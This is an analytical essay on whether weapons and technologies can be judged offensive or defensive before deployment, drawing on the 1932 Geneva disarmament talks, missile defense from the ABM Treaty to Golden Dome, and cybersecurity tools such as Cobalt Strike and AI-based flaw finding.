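The delegates may have disagreed because the question was too hard, or because their governments had told them what to say. Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, favored the second explanation in a telegram of May 31, 1932, *Acting Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*. He called the experts' reply on tanks "verbose, indeterminate and inconclusive" and reported the view of Colonel Strong, an American officer on the committee, that political preoccupations had caused the failure. On this account, the countries defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties denied them, France wanted no limits on mechanized warfare, and Britain feared limits on its lighter vehicles. The Soviet delegation said much the same about the experts in a footnote to the land report.

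The Americans were hardly neutral themselves, since they had cleared the battleships and carriers of their own large fleet. The major powers' positions follow their interests closely:

| Country | Not offensive | Offensive or otherwise objectionable | Its situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Battleships, carriers | Submarines | Large surface fleet |
| Britain | Battleships, carriers in themselves, light tanks | Heavy tanks; submarines, as a danger to civilians | Large surface fleet, small army |
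| France | Submarines, fortresses, tanks under 70 tons | Large battleships | Strong army, fortified border |
| Japan | Battleships, submarines | Carriers | Smaller navy than Britain or the United States |
| Germany | Battleships up to 10,000 tons | All tanks, all military aircraft, submarines, border fortresses | Allowed battleships up to 10,000 tons, but no tanks, submarines or air force |

In July 1932, the British government told Parliament that it wanted to abolish tanks over 20 tons because they were especially suitable for attack (Hansard, 1932). It said that lighter tanks were not specifically offensive, but it also openly stated Britain's interest in keeping them, saying that its small volunteer army could not give them up because they made up for its lack of men.

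The dispute was about more than facts, as was clearest in the air commission. Nineteen delegations wanted its report to mention that the air weapons most effective against a country's defenses might also be the most useful for defending one's own country. Twenty-two opposed including this, although they did not deny that it was true.

Honest and neutral experts would still have disagreed on some points. British officers doubted that light tanks could cross undamaged trenches, while others maintained that tanks of only seven tons had been effective against strongly organized positions. A week of field trials could have settled that question, but not whether a given gun was more useful to France or to a country attacking France, because that depended on who had which forts and who would move first. The conference is therefore good evidence that interested parties will disagree, but weaker evidence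 about whether a disinterested panel would agree.

### Historians with the benefit of hindsight

Historians are closer to disinterested judges, since few of them have a stake in how past weapons are classified. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, Levy found that they broadly agreed about some long periods. They thought defenders had the advantage from about 1200 to 1450, and attackers had it for roughly the next 75 years, when cannon were breaking old walls. Most also thought that defense was stronger from the middle of the nineteenth century to the 1920s, and attack stronger from 1930 to 1945. They disagreed about the period from 1525 to 1650, part of the eighteenth century, and the nuclear age.

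Levy nevertheless judged the concept too vague to be useful in theoretical work, because writers defined it differently. Some meant how easily an army could conquer territory, while others meant the features of weapons, the resources an attacker needed, or the reward for striking first. These measures can produce opposite classifications. Nuclear weapons make it very hard to conquer a country that has them, but they may also reward whoever fires first, so two historians could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the nuclear age favored defense. They could also agree on a label for different reasons.

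The agreement that Levy did find is little evidence that weapons can be classified in advance, because the historians already knew how the wars had turned out. The importance of cannon is easy to see for a historian who knows that besiegers kept winning after 1450. Historians were also classifying whole periods of warfare, in which tactics and organization mattered as much as equipment. Napoleon's victories, for example, owed more to how he raised and moved his armies than to any new weapon.

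### The mistake of 1914

Before the First World War, Europe's generals and statesmen largely agreed that attackers would have the advantage, and they were wrong. The French army trained to attack in almost any circumstances. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France within weeks before turning on Russia. By the end of 1914 a line of trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and for more than three years no offensive moved it very far.

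The weapons were familiar, since armies had owned machine guns and quick-firing artillery for years. In 1898 Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published a six-volume study predicting that modern firepower would drive soldiers into trenches and make frontal attacks ruinous. European observers then watched infantry attack trenches and machine guns in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The losses were terrible, but Japan had attacked and won, and many observers concluded that troops with enough spirit could still succeed.

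The political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder, writing separately in 1984, traced part of the error to the armies. Officers had reasons to prefer attack, which lets them choose the time and place of battle and justifies a larger force. If they are right, the error came partly from the assessors' own interests, as did much of the disagreement at Geneva, but in 1914 those interests aligned and produced a consensus. If every expert in a field calls its products defensive, a funder should ask whether they would all benefit from saying so.

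Bloch's case shows that someone could judge the weapons correctly in advance from public information. But a reader in 1900 would have needed some way to know that Bloch, a banker, was right and the generals were wrong. Bloch also wrongly thought that war between great powers had become practically impossible because it would ruin everyone who tried it. The advantage of defense varied from place to place. On the much longer eastern front, where armies were spread more thinly, attackers continued to win large amounts of ground.

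### The later defense of the theory

Offense-defense theory, which predicts that war is more likely when attack is easy, survived Levy's criticism. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) lists the usual objections, beginning with the claim that weapons can't be classified as offensive or defensive, and finds many of them unpersuasive. Scholars have used the theory to explain the outbreak of the First World War, arms races and the choice of allies, and this range makes it worth repairing.

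Lynn-Jones makes a large concession to repair the theory, however. He proposes that scholars stop trying to define "the" offense-defense balance and accept that they have several theories, with different balances for the world, a region or a pair of states. This answers Levy's complaint about vagueness if each writer says which balance they mean. Critics who tested various versions of the theory concluded that they could not predict the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars, and the proposal does not address that finding. One participant at a conference on the theory in 2000 thought the lack of evidence was reason enough to give it up.

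In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) defends a narrower role for the offense-defense balance. States compete for political reasons unrelated to weapons. But a government that wants its neighbor's territory still has to decide whether it can take it without unacceptable losses, which depends on technology and geography. Blagden points out that even scholars who dismiss the balance rely on it, for instance when they argue that oceans protect countries from invasion. This seems right, and decisions to go to war would be hard to explain without some such idea.

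Blagden does not think the balance reveals what a government intends. An aggressor can buy forces that look defensive to deceive its neighbors, and later use many of them to attack. Blagden therefore rejects Jervis's hope that states could reassure one another by buying recognizably protective weapons. Blagden's argument could be correct even if nobody could classify any individual device, because it concerns what a particular state can do with all its forces in a particular place.

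### Weapons that do not exist yet

The delegates at Geneva had penetration tables and the experience of four years of recent war, yet they could agree only on the largest guns. Someone assessing a new technology has much less evidence, and experts may not even agree on what an untried technology can do.

Classifying a technology before it is deployed may be easier in one respect, because few governments have a stockpile to protect that early, whereas the delegates mostly defended weapons that their countries owned or hoped to own. The people building the technology do have an interest, but a review panel can leave them out. The seven countries' approach to aircraft would also suit such a panel, which could classify the clear cases at each end and admit that it has no rule for the cases in between, of which there would probably be many.

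Numerical limits are unlikely to last. The air commission's members worried that technical progress would soon make any formula obsolete, and the tank limits failed within eight years. The chemical committee avoided this problem. Instead of listing substances, it defined them by their harmful effect on people and animals, so that the definition would cover chemicals nobody had discovered yet. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and the committee's wording would have covered it.

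But Schrader was looking for an insecticide, and the committee's test applied to a substance only when someone used it against an enemy. The Soviet delegation had complained in 1932 that a rule about use in wartime does nothing about preparation in peacetime. An official who applied the test to the insecticide project before it began would have found no reason to object.

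## Is air and missile defense defensive?

The label "defensive" can be wrong for air and missile defense, even though this looks like the easiest technology to classify. Interceptors, usually guided rockets, destroy aircraft, missiles or drones on the way to their targets, and they have saved many lives in Israel and Ukraine. But these defenses can also give their owner more reason to attack first, and armies can use many interceptors against targets on the ground.

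### A shield too weak for a full attack

The strategic problem mostly concerns nuclear missiles. Suppose a country has 80 interceptors, each sure to destroy one warhead, and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival fires them all, 920 get through and the interceptors make almost no difference. But if the country strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can retaliate with only 100, of which 20 get through.

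The shield stops 80 warheads in both cases. It is worth more in the second because the first few dozen warheads to arrive do most of the damage. If each one destroys 2% of whatever remains of the country's cities, then n warheads destroy a share of 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Attack on the shielded country | Warheads fired | Cities destroyed without the shield | Cities destroyed with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
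| Rival strikes first with everything | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Rival retaliates after losing 90% of its warheads | 100 | 87% | 33% |
| Accidental launch, or attack by a minor power | 10 | 18% | 0% |

Without the shield, striking first reduces the country's losses from nearly everything to 87%, which would tempt almost no one. With the shield, it reduces them to 33%. Because the shield makes striking first more rewarding, it fails the first-strike test. The same 80 interceptors would protect everyone from an accidental launch of ten warheads without threatening anyone.

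Assessing total harm requires weighing these effects against each other. If each country's cities count as 100 points, stopping the accidental attack saves 18 points, while a war that starts with a first strike destroys about 133 if the victim loses nearly everything. Leaving aside wars that would have happened anyway, the shield lowers expected harm only if the accident is more than about seven times as likely as the extra war. Nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

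The result also depends on how the rival reacts. For 100 of its warheads to get through after a first strike, 180 must now survive that strike. If the rival buys more of the same kind, it needs 1,800 in total, so 80 interceptors lead to 800 new warheads. It could instead put missiles on submarines or trucks, where more would survive, which would remove much of the danger. Or it could plan to launch as soon as its radars show an attack, which makes war by false alarm more likely.

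The 90% figure is the weakest part of the argument, because submarines at sea are very hard to find. A leader would also have to trust interceptors that had never faced a real nuclear attack, while still expecting to lose a third of the country's cities. Few leaders would take that risk in peacetime. The argument is stronger in a crisis, when leaders may think war is coming anyway, and against a rival whose arsenal is small or easy to find.

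### From the ABM Treaty to the Strategic Defense Initiative

American officials made this kind of argument before either superpower had much missile defense. In 1967 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States would answer Soviet missile defenses with more missiles. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied that defense was moral and offense immoral. A few months later, McNamara argued publicly that a large system against the Soviet Union would only speed up the arms race, and in the same speech announced a small one against China, which had very few weapons.

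The Soviet government later accepted much of the American view. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, as amended in 1974, each side could defend one site with at most 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States put its interceptors beside missile silos in North Dakota and closed the site within months. Interceptors beside silos make retaliation more certain, so they pass the first-strike test much more easily than the same interceptors spread around a country's cities.

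The treaty also prohibited testing anti-aircraft missiles against long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither side could build a hidden shield out of them. In 1997, American and Russian negotiators agreed on more exact limits, which clearly permitted a system if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second and its test targets no faster than 5. The agreement never took effect, but engineers could have checked those speeds much more easily than the delegates of 1932 could check whether a tank was offensive.

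In March 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed a far larger shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. He admitted in the same speech that defenses combined with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said the aim was to disarm the Soviet Union.

Reagan responded by offering to share the technology. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously from a government that would not even share milking machines. Sharing would not have solved the problem unless the shield was nearly perfect. If the two countries in the example each have 80 interceptors, each can cut its losses to 33% by striking first, and each knows the other can too.

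In 1985, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze proposed three conditions for a missile shield. It had to work, survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the Soviet Union would have to spend to overcome the expansion. Engineers could estimate all of this before deployment. By 1993, the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative without deploying a shield.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began deploying a small missile defense system against countries such as North Korea. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced new Russian weapons for getting past missile defenses and called them a response to the American withdrawal. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, use this episode to explain how a defense system can be dangerous even if it is ineffective. Rivals plan for what the system might become, so a huge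 budget and an ambitious goal can provoke them. Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and Russia might have built some of the weapons regardless. But the expense of building weapons to evade missile defenses suggests that Russia was worried about those defenses.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Pentagon puts the cost of the program, now known as Golden Dome, at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares cost estimates for Congress, estimated that a system that could broadly carry out the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures may be for different systems, because the Pentagon had not published its design and CBO had to assume one.

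More than half of CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit. They must reach a missile during the few minutes its engines burn, and at any moment most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a 2026 study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimates how many satellites are needed with a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller used for Soviet missile fields. CBO's design needs 7,800 satellites to engage about ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together. The satellites wear out in five years, so nearly 1,600 must be replaced each year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. At CBO's price of $22 million each, the replacements cost about $34 billion a year.

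This layer fails Nitze's cost condition by a wide margin. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* puts it at $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that its own new intercontinental missile, the Sentinel, would cost a little over $200 million apiece, including silos and control centers. If the constellation had to grow in proportion to the attack, countering an eleventh missile would cost the defender hundreds of times what the missile cost the attacker. Ground-based interceptors are much cheaper, and one hit from orbit can destroy a missile carrying several warheads, but neither comes close to offsetting a difference that large.

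CBO expects its design to handle an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but expects a full Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm it. The shield in the worked example has the same strengths and weaknesses. CBO's two main ground-based layers hold 372 interceptors. With four interceptors fired at each warhead, they could engage about 93 warheads, close to the 100 that survive in the example. CBO calls the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how effective an adversary thinks the shield is and how the adversary responds.

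The best case for Golden Dome is that it would defend against small attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) argues that an enemy might fire a few nuclear missiles to force concessions, and that North Korean and Iranian missiles may one day match Russia's in sophistication, though not in number. The program has moved toward defending against small attacks. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would protect against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on national leaders. Protecting the people who would order retaliation makes a first strike against the United States less attractive, so the first stage looks more defensive than the original order did. A second stage,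 due by 2035, would add more advanced technology.

Russia and China object to the whole project. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's foreign ministry, makes the first-strike argument almost exactly as in the example, saying that a country could attack first and then use missile defense to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike." In May 2026, three months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired, they repeated the objection in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

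Neither government is a neutral judge. Russia still defends Moscow with interceptors, and CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* notes that China has tested a weapon that can deliver a warhead from orbit. *The end of nuclear arms control?*, from the Stockholm research center SCEEUS, points out that the 2025 statement cites no document for its principle that offensive and defensive arms are inseparable. But such documents exist, including the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, whose preamble recognized the connection.

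Another of their objections is easier to check, because an assessor could have done so by reading Trump's order. The order also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch, which would usually mean attacking another country's territory or computer networks. RIA Novosti reported in *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере «Золотого купола»* (2026) that Russia's envoy Gennady Gatilov said in August 2026 that the program included offensive strike capabilities, and he had a point about this part of it.

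The size of the shield is uncertain. In November 2026 a Senate committee's draft bill cut the $17 billion request for Golden Dome (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The same week, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

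### Interceptors as strike weapons

A long-range interceptor is a fast rocket with a guidance system and, in most older designs, an explosive warhead. An army can therefore aim it at a building instead of an airplane.

The American Nike Hercules missile, which entered service in 1958 to shoot down bombers, had a ground-attack mode from early on. The United States supplied it to South Korea, whose engineers used it as the model for a ballistic missile tested in 1978. That missile's successor, the first Hyunmoo, looked much like a Nike Hercules and could fly about 180 kilometers, far enough to reach Pyongyang from just south of the border. China also turned its copy of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile into a short-range ballistic missile and sold it to Iran.

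Russia has used the S-300, a Soviet-designed air defense system, against Ukrainian cities without rebuilding it to this extent. In July 2022 Britain's defense ministry said that Russia was firing air defense missiles at ground targets because it was short of ground-attack missiles. The ministry expected many to miss their targets and kill civilians, since the warheads were designed for aircraft and the crews had little training in ground attack. Kharkiv, about 30 kilometers from the Russian border, has suffered many of these strikes. The S-300 is a poor weapon against a bunker, but its inaccuracy matters much less when the attacker is willing to hit any part of a city.

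Some newer interceptors carry no explosive and destroy their target by colliding with it. This makes them much less useful against buildings, but they can still hit satellites. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite with an SM-3, a missile built to stop ballistic missiles. The Navy's SM-6, which is mainly for air defense, sank a retired frigate in a 2016 test. CBO's design for Golden Dome includes later versions of both missiles.

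Treaty negotiators knew that interceptors could be converted to strike targets on the ground. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles exempted any missile that its owner had developed and tested solely against objects not on the Earth's surface. The 1932 exemption for anti-aircraft incendiary shells worked similarly. Such a rule is easy to apply as long as inspectors can watch the tests, but it classifies a missile by what its owner has done so far, which is weak evidence of what the missile could do in a war.

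### Rockets and drones over cities

Israel's Iron Dome has the best-known defensive record. Its computers predict where each rocket will land, and it normally fires only at those heading for populated areas. According to the Israeli military, militants in Gaza fired about 1,500 rockets during eight days of fighting in November 2012, of which Iron Dome intercepted 421 and 58 landed in built-up areas. By those figures, it stopped about seven in eight of the rockets that threatened populated areas. The physicist Theodore Postol studied videos of the interceptions and argued that the true rate was far lower. Casualty figures cannot settle the dispute because sirens and shelters also save lives, but Israel has kept buying the system through several larger wars.

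Comparing the price of one interceptor with that of one rocket overstates the defender's cost disadvantage. Published estimates put an Iron Dome interceptor at around $50,000 and a simple rocket at several hundred dollars. At $800 a rocket, the ratio is more than 60 to 1. But Iron Dome did not try to intercept most of the rockets in 2012. Its 421 interceptions would have cost about $21 million at one interceptor each, against about $1.2 million for all the rockets, or roughly 17 to 1. A rich country can afford that for a long time, and $50,000 is a low price for preventing a rocket from hitting an apartment block.

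Air defense is harder for poorer defenders because an interceptor can cost far more than the weapon it destroys. The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each. Ukraine therefore saves its Patriots for ballistic missiles and uses guns, jamming and small interceptor drones against the rest. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, less than the cost of the drones they destroy. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* also favors a combination of methods for protecting military bases. Cheap interceptor drones are also among the easiest defenses to use for attack, since a pilot can fly much the same machine into a truck.

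City defenses can also make striking first more attractive. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, destroyed many of its missile launchers on the ground, and then reported intercepting about 86% of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired back. About 30 people died in Israel and, by the Iranian government's count, about 1,000 in Iran. The sequence matches the worked example, but with conventional warheads instead of nuclear ones. Israel had other reasons to attack, above all Iran's nuclear program, and might have done so without missile defenses, but the interceptors greatly reduced the damage from Iran's retaliation.

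### What an assessor could have said at the design stage

An interceptor's range, warhead and guidance are all known before its first launch, so an engineer with the plans can judge whether it would make a usable strike weapon. An engineer could have said that Nike Hercules would, since its designers intended it to have that ability. Iron Dome's interceptor has a short range and a small warhead, and Israel already had far better weapons for hitting buildings, so an engineer could have ruled out that use.

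Cost would have been a worse basis for judging Iron Dome. When Israel chose the design in 2007, critics objected that expensive interceptors could never keep up with homemade rockets. The interceptors did cost more than the rockets, but the critics' comparison left out the value of what the rockets would have hit.

An assessor of a nuclear shield could have compared the number of interceptors with the number of warheads likely to survive a first strike, as American analysts did in the 1960s. This would have supported classifying the shield as defensive against accidents and small arsenals, but dangerous once it was large enough to stop a major rival's retaliation. The assessor could not have known how the rival would respond or whether a later government would enlarge the system. The ABM Treaty addressed the risk of enlargement by limiting the number and location of interceptors. It held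 for 30 years, until the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice.

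## Are cybersecurity tools defensive?

Some cybersecurity tools are easy to classify as defensive, but tools that look for weaknesses are not, because attackers want to find the same weaknesses. A program for breaking into networks works the same way for a hired tester and a thief. An engineer can check an interceptor's range and warhead, but can't tell from inspecting the program whether its user has the network owner's permission.

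### Why defenders use attackers' methods

A company that has bought firewalls, alarms and antivirus software still doesn't know whether they would stop an intruder. One way to find out is a penetration test, in which the company pays specialists to break in and report how they did it.

Security testers have to imitate real intruders, who try to avoid detection. A test with software that every detection system already recognizes would reveal very little. The better a testing tool imitates an attacker, the more useful it is to both testers and attackers.

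Attackers and defenders are as hard to tell apart as their software. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* argues that attack and defense take similar skills, so a military can stay ready for offensive operations while concentrating on defense. This helps a government that mainly wants to protect its own networks. But, as in Jervis's security dilemma, its rivals could reasonably fear a training program that it honestly describes as defensive.

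### Cobalt Strike

Raphael Mudge, an American security engineer, released Cobalt Strike in 2012 for red teams, the specialists who play the attacker in a security test. The program simulates what an intruder does after getting into a first computer. A component called Beacon stays on that computer and runs commands from the tester's server, so the tester can see how far an intruder could go and whether anyone notices.

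Fortra, the company that now owns Cobalt Strike, vets its customers. Since the mid-2010s, criminals have got around the vetting by trading copies of older versions on illegal markets. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, the training guides and videos that come with the legal product helped make it popular with criminals, who could use it with little skill or money.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked the ransomware families associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hospitals canceled procedures and delivered chemotherapy late. In 2021, attackers using one of the copies took over more than 80% of the Irish health service's computer system. Microsoft also counted attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.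 Some users of the copies worked for governments, including those of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran.

These figures show that misuse was common, but not how much harm Cobalt Strike added. The 68 attacks are all those linked to certain ransomware families, and Cobalt Strike may not have been used in every one. Criminals would have carried out some of them with another program. No one has counted the break-ins that companies avoided because a red team found the weakness first. After more than a decade of use, it is still unclear whether Cobalt Strike has lowered total harm, so an assessor's prediction from 2012 would be hard to grade even if it had been perfectly recorded.

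The efforts to stop the misuse are better documented. In March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-industry security group to disrupt the servers behind the illegal copies. In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency led an international operation against 690 instances at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week. In early 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies in circulation had fallen by 80% in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains.

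A later count by the security company Recorded Future is less encouraging. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers it detected for tools of this kind in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that drop came from tracking more tools, and detections of Cobalt Strike itself fell only slightly. Fortra counted copies and Recorded Future counted servers, over different periods, so both could be right. Some criminals may have switched to rival tools, several of which became more common in the same year. RedGuard's share, for instance, rose from about 2% to 5%.

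Metasploit was the second most common tool in Recorded Future's count, at a little over 10%. Anyone can download it for free, without vetting. An assessor who expected the more tightly controlled product to be misused less would therefore probably have ranked the two in the wrong order, although some of the servers counted may belong to legitimate testers.

### How export controls caught the defenders

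Governments have tried to define the dangerous tools in law. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export license. During the Arab Spring, activists learned that Western companies had supplied surveillance software to repressive governments. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013.

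The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software as software built or altered to escape monitoring or get past a computer's protections, and that also extracts data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. They placed export controls on the programs used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it, but not on intrusion software itself. They meant to control the kind of toolkit that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies, but penetration testers use programs with the same functions.

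*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule from the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security, expressly covered penetration-testing products and private research on vulnerabilities, and would have required a license to export them anywhere except Canada. A researcher in Texas who wanted to warn a German company about a flaw in its software might have needed a license to send the code that demonstrated it, leaving the flaw open while the application was pending. Security companies also complained that the definition covered ordinary protective products, because these change how other programs on a computer run.

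The bureau received almost 300 comments. Its later rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), summarizes the main objections that the text covered more than its drafters intended, burdened legitimate business, and could cripple research. The United States dropped the draft and asked the other members to change the wording. They refused in 2016 but agreed in December 2017.

The new text covers software designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas the old text covered anything designed to operate or communicate with it. The new text also exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and programs that only install basic updates. Whether a piece of code needs a license can therefore depend on why someone sends it.

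The 2021 American rule, issued eight years after the original agreement, went further in this direction, relying much more on who was buying the tools and why than on what the code could do. It lets companies export the controlled tools to most countries without an individual license, but not to many government buyers in listed countries, and not if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

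That seems a better rule because it is based on what separates a tester from a thief, but it still has gaps. Hinck noted that the status of legitimate tools outside the two exempted activities remained unclear. The narrower wording also appears to cover Cobalt Strike, whose main function is command and control. Export rules do little to stop a criminal who downloads a pirated copy.

### When both sides search harder

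Programs that search for flaws raise a different difficulty, since attackers and defenders may both get better at searching. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models how the number of zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, changes as both sides invest more.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same probability p of finding any one of them. The attacker finds 100p flaws. If the two searches are independent, the defender has also found a share p of those, and closes them. The attacker can still use 100·p(1−p):

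| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Found by the attacker | Of these, closed by the defender | Still usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |

The same tool for finding software flaws could help either attackers or defenders, depending on how well both already search. When both search badly, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker new ones. When both search well, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds them independently, a tool that raises both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the number the attacker can use from 9 to 16. A tool that raises the chance from 0.45 to 0.9 also doubles it, but reduces the number of usable flaws from about 25 to 9.

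An assessor would need to know p, which is difficult because nobody knows how many flaws a program has. But the assessor can estimate p by comparing what two independent teams find. If each team finds 20 flaws and only 2 are the same, each has found about a tenth of the other's flaws, so p is roughly 0.1 and the program has about 200 flaws. If some flaws are easier for everyone to find, the true p is lower.

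The limited evidence on real software suggests that p is low. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the computer scientist Eric Rescorla, who argued that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have already found it. They also cite a 2017 RAND Corporation study that supports his claim but does not settle it. If Rescorla is right, better search tools would help attackers first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is unrealistic for software that changes every week. Their assumption that the two sides search independently, however, is unfavorable to the defender. If both sides use the same automated tool, they may find many of the same flaws, and if they find exactly the same 50, the attacker has none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that relaxing such assumptions changes the numbers but not the general pattern, in which attackers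 benefit first and defenders later.

A defender that a single flaw could ruin may not be safe even in the later stage. If each side finds 99 of every 100 flaws, the attacker in the model still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that analysts can forecast the effect of having more of an existing capability better than the effect of a new kind of attack, because people work out the tactics for a new attack by trial and error. A tool that finds software flaws faster extends an existing capability, so an assessor can at least say before deployment what determines whether it is defensive.

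### Flaws that stay open

In the model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers that still lacked the patch, including many in British hospitals.

To include this delay, let q be the share of the defender's discoveries that an organization has actually fixed. The attacker can then use 100·p(1−qp) of the flaws it has found:

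| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All discoveries fixed | 80% fixed | 50% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 50 |

If the organization fixes everything it discovers, the danger peaks at p = 0.5. If it fixes only a fraction q of its discoveries, the danger peaks at p = 1/(2q). Better searching on both sides therefore never makes the organization safer if it fixes half of its discoveries or fewer.

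Slow organizations are probably worse off than the table indicates, because attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixes. If attackers can exploit every flaw that either side has found, then at p = 0.1 the defenders' published discoveries raise the number of usable flaws from the 10 attackers found on their own to 19 for an organization that installs no repairs, and lower it from 10 to 9 for one that installs every repair at once. The harm to the first organization is nine times the benefit to the second. At p = 0.9, the number rises from 90 to 99 for the first and falls from 90 to 9 for the second, so the benefit is nine times the harm.

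Turning a repair into a working attack takes effort, so these figures are the worst case for slow organizations, but many organizations are slow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Some businesses without such a policy may still update quickly because their computers do it automatically, so 32% is not an estimate of q.

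Murphy and Stone argue that many of these companies have been safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and choose better targets. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled labor and has a 2% chance of yielding a $100,000 ransom. The expected income is only $2,000, so a sensible criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI reduces the labor cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defenses have not changed. This is an argument about incentives, and Murphy and Stone did not measure whether attacks on such firms have increased. The outcome also depends on whether AI makes updating cheaper for these firms, though they expect that to help only to a limited extent.

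### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Well-equipped defenders already benefit from AI. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used it to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. The developers fixed the flaw before releasing the affected version. In July 2025, Google said the same AI project had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

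The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code into which the organizers had inserted flaws. Together they found 54 of the inserted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the code. The average cost was about $152 per task.

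This was a strong result for defense, and AI models have improved a lot since then. At face value, the result corresponds to a p close to 0.9 with 80% of discoveries fixed. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, no single team found all 54, and repairs written in a contest still have to be installed. DARPA also arranged for the teams to publish their systems, which should help volunteers who maintain free software but also lets attackers use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

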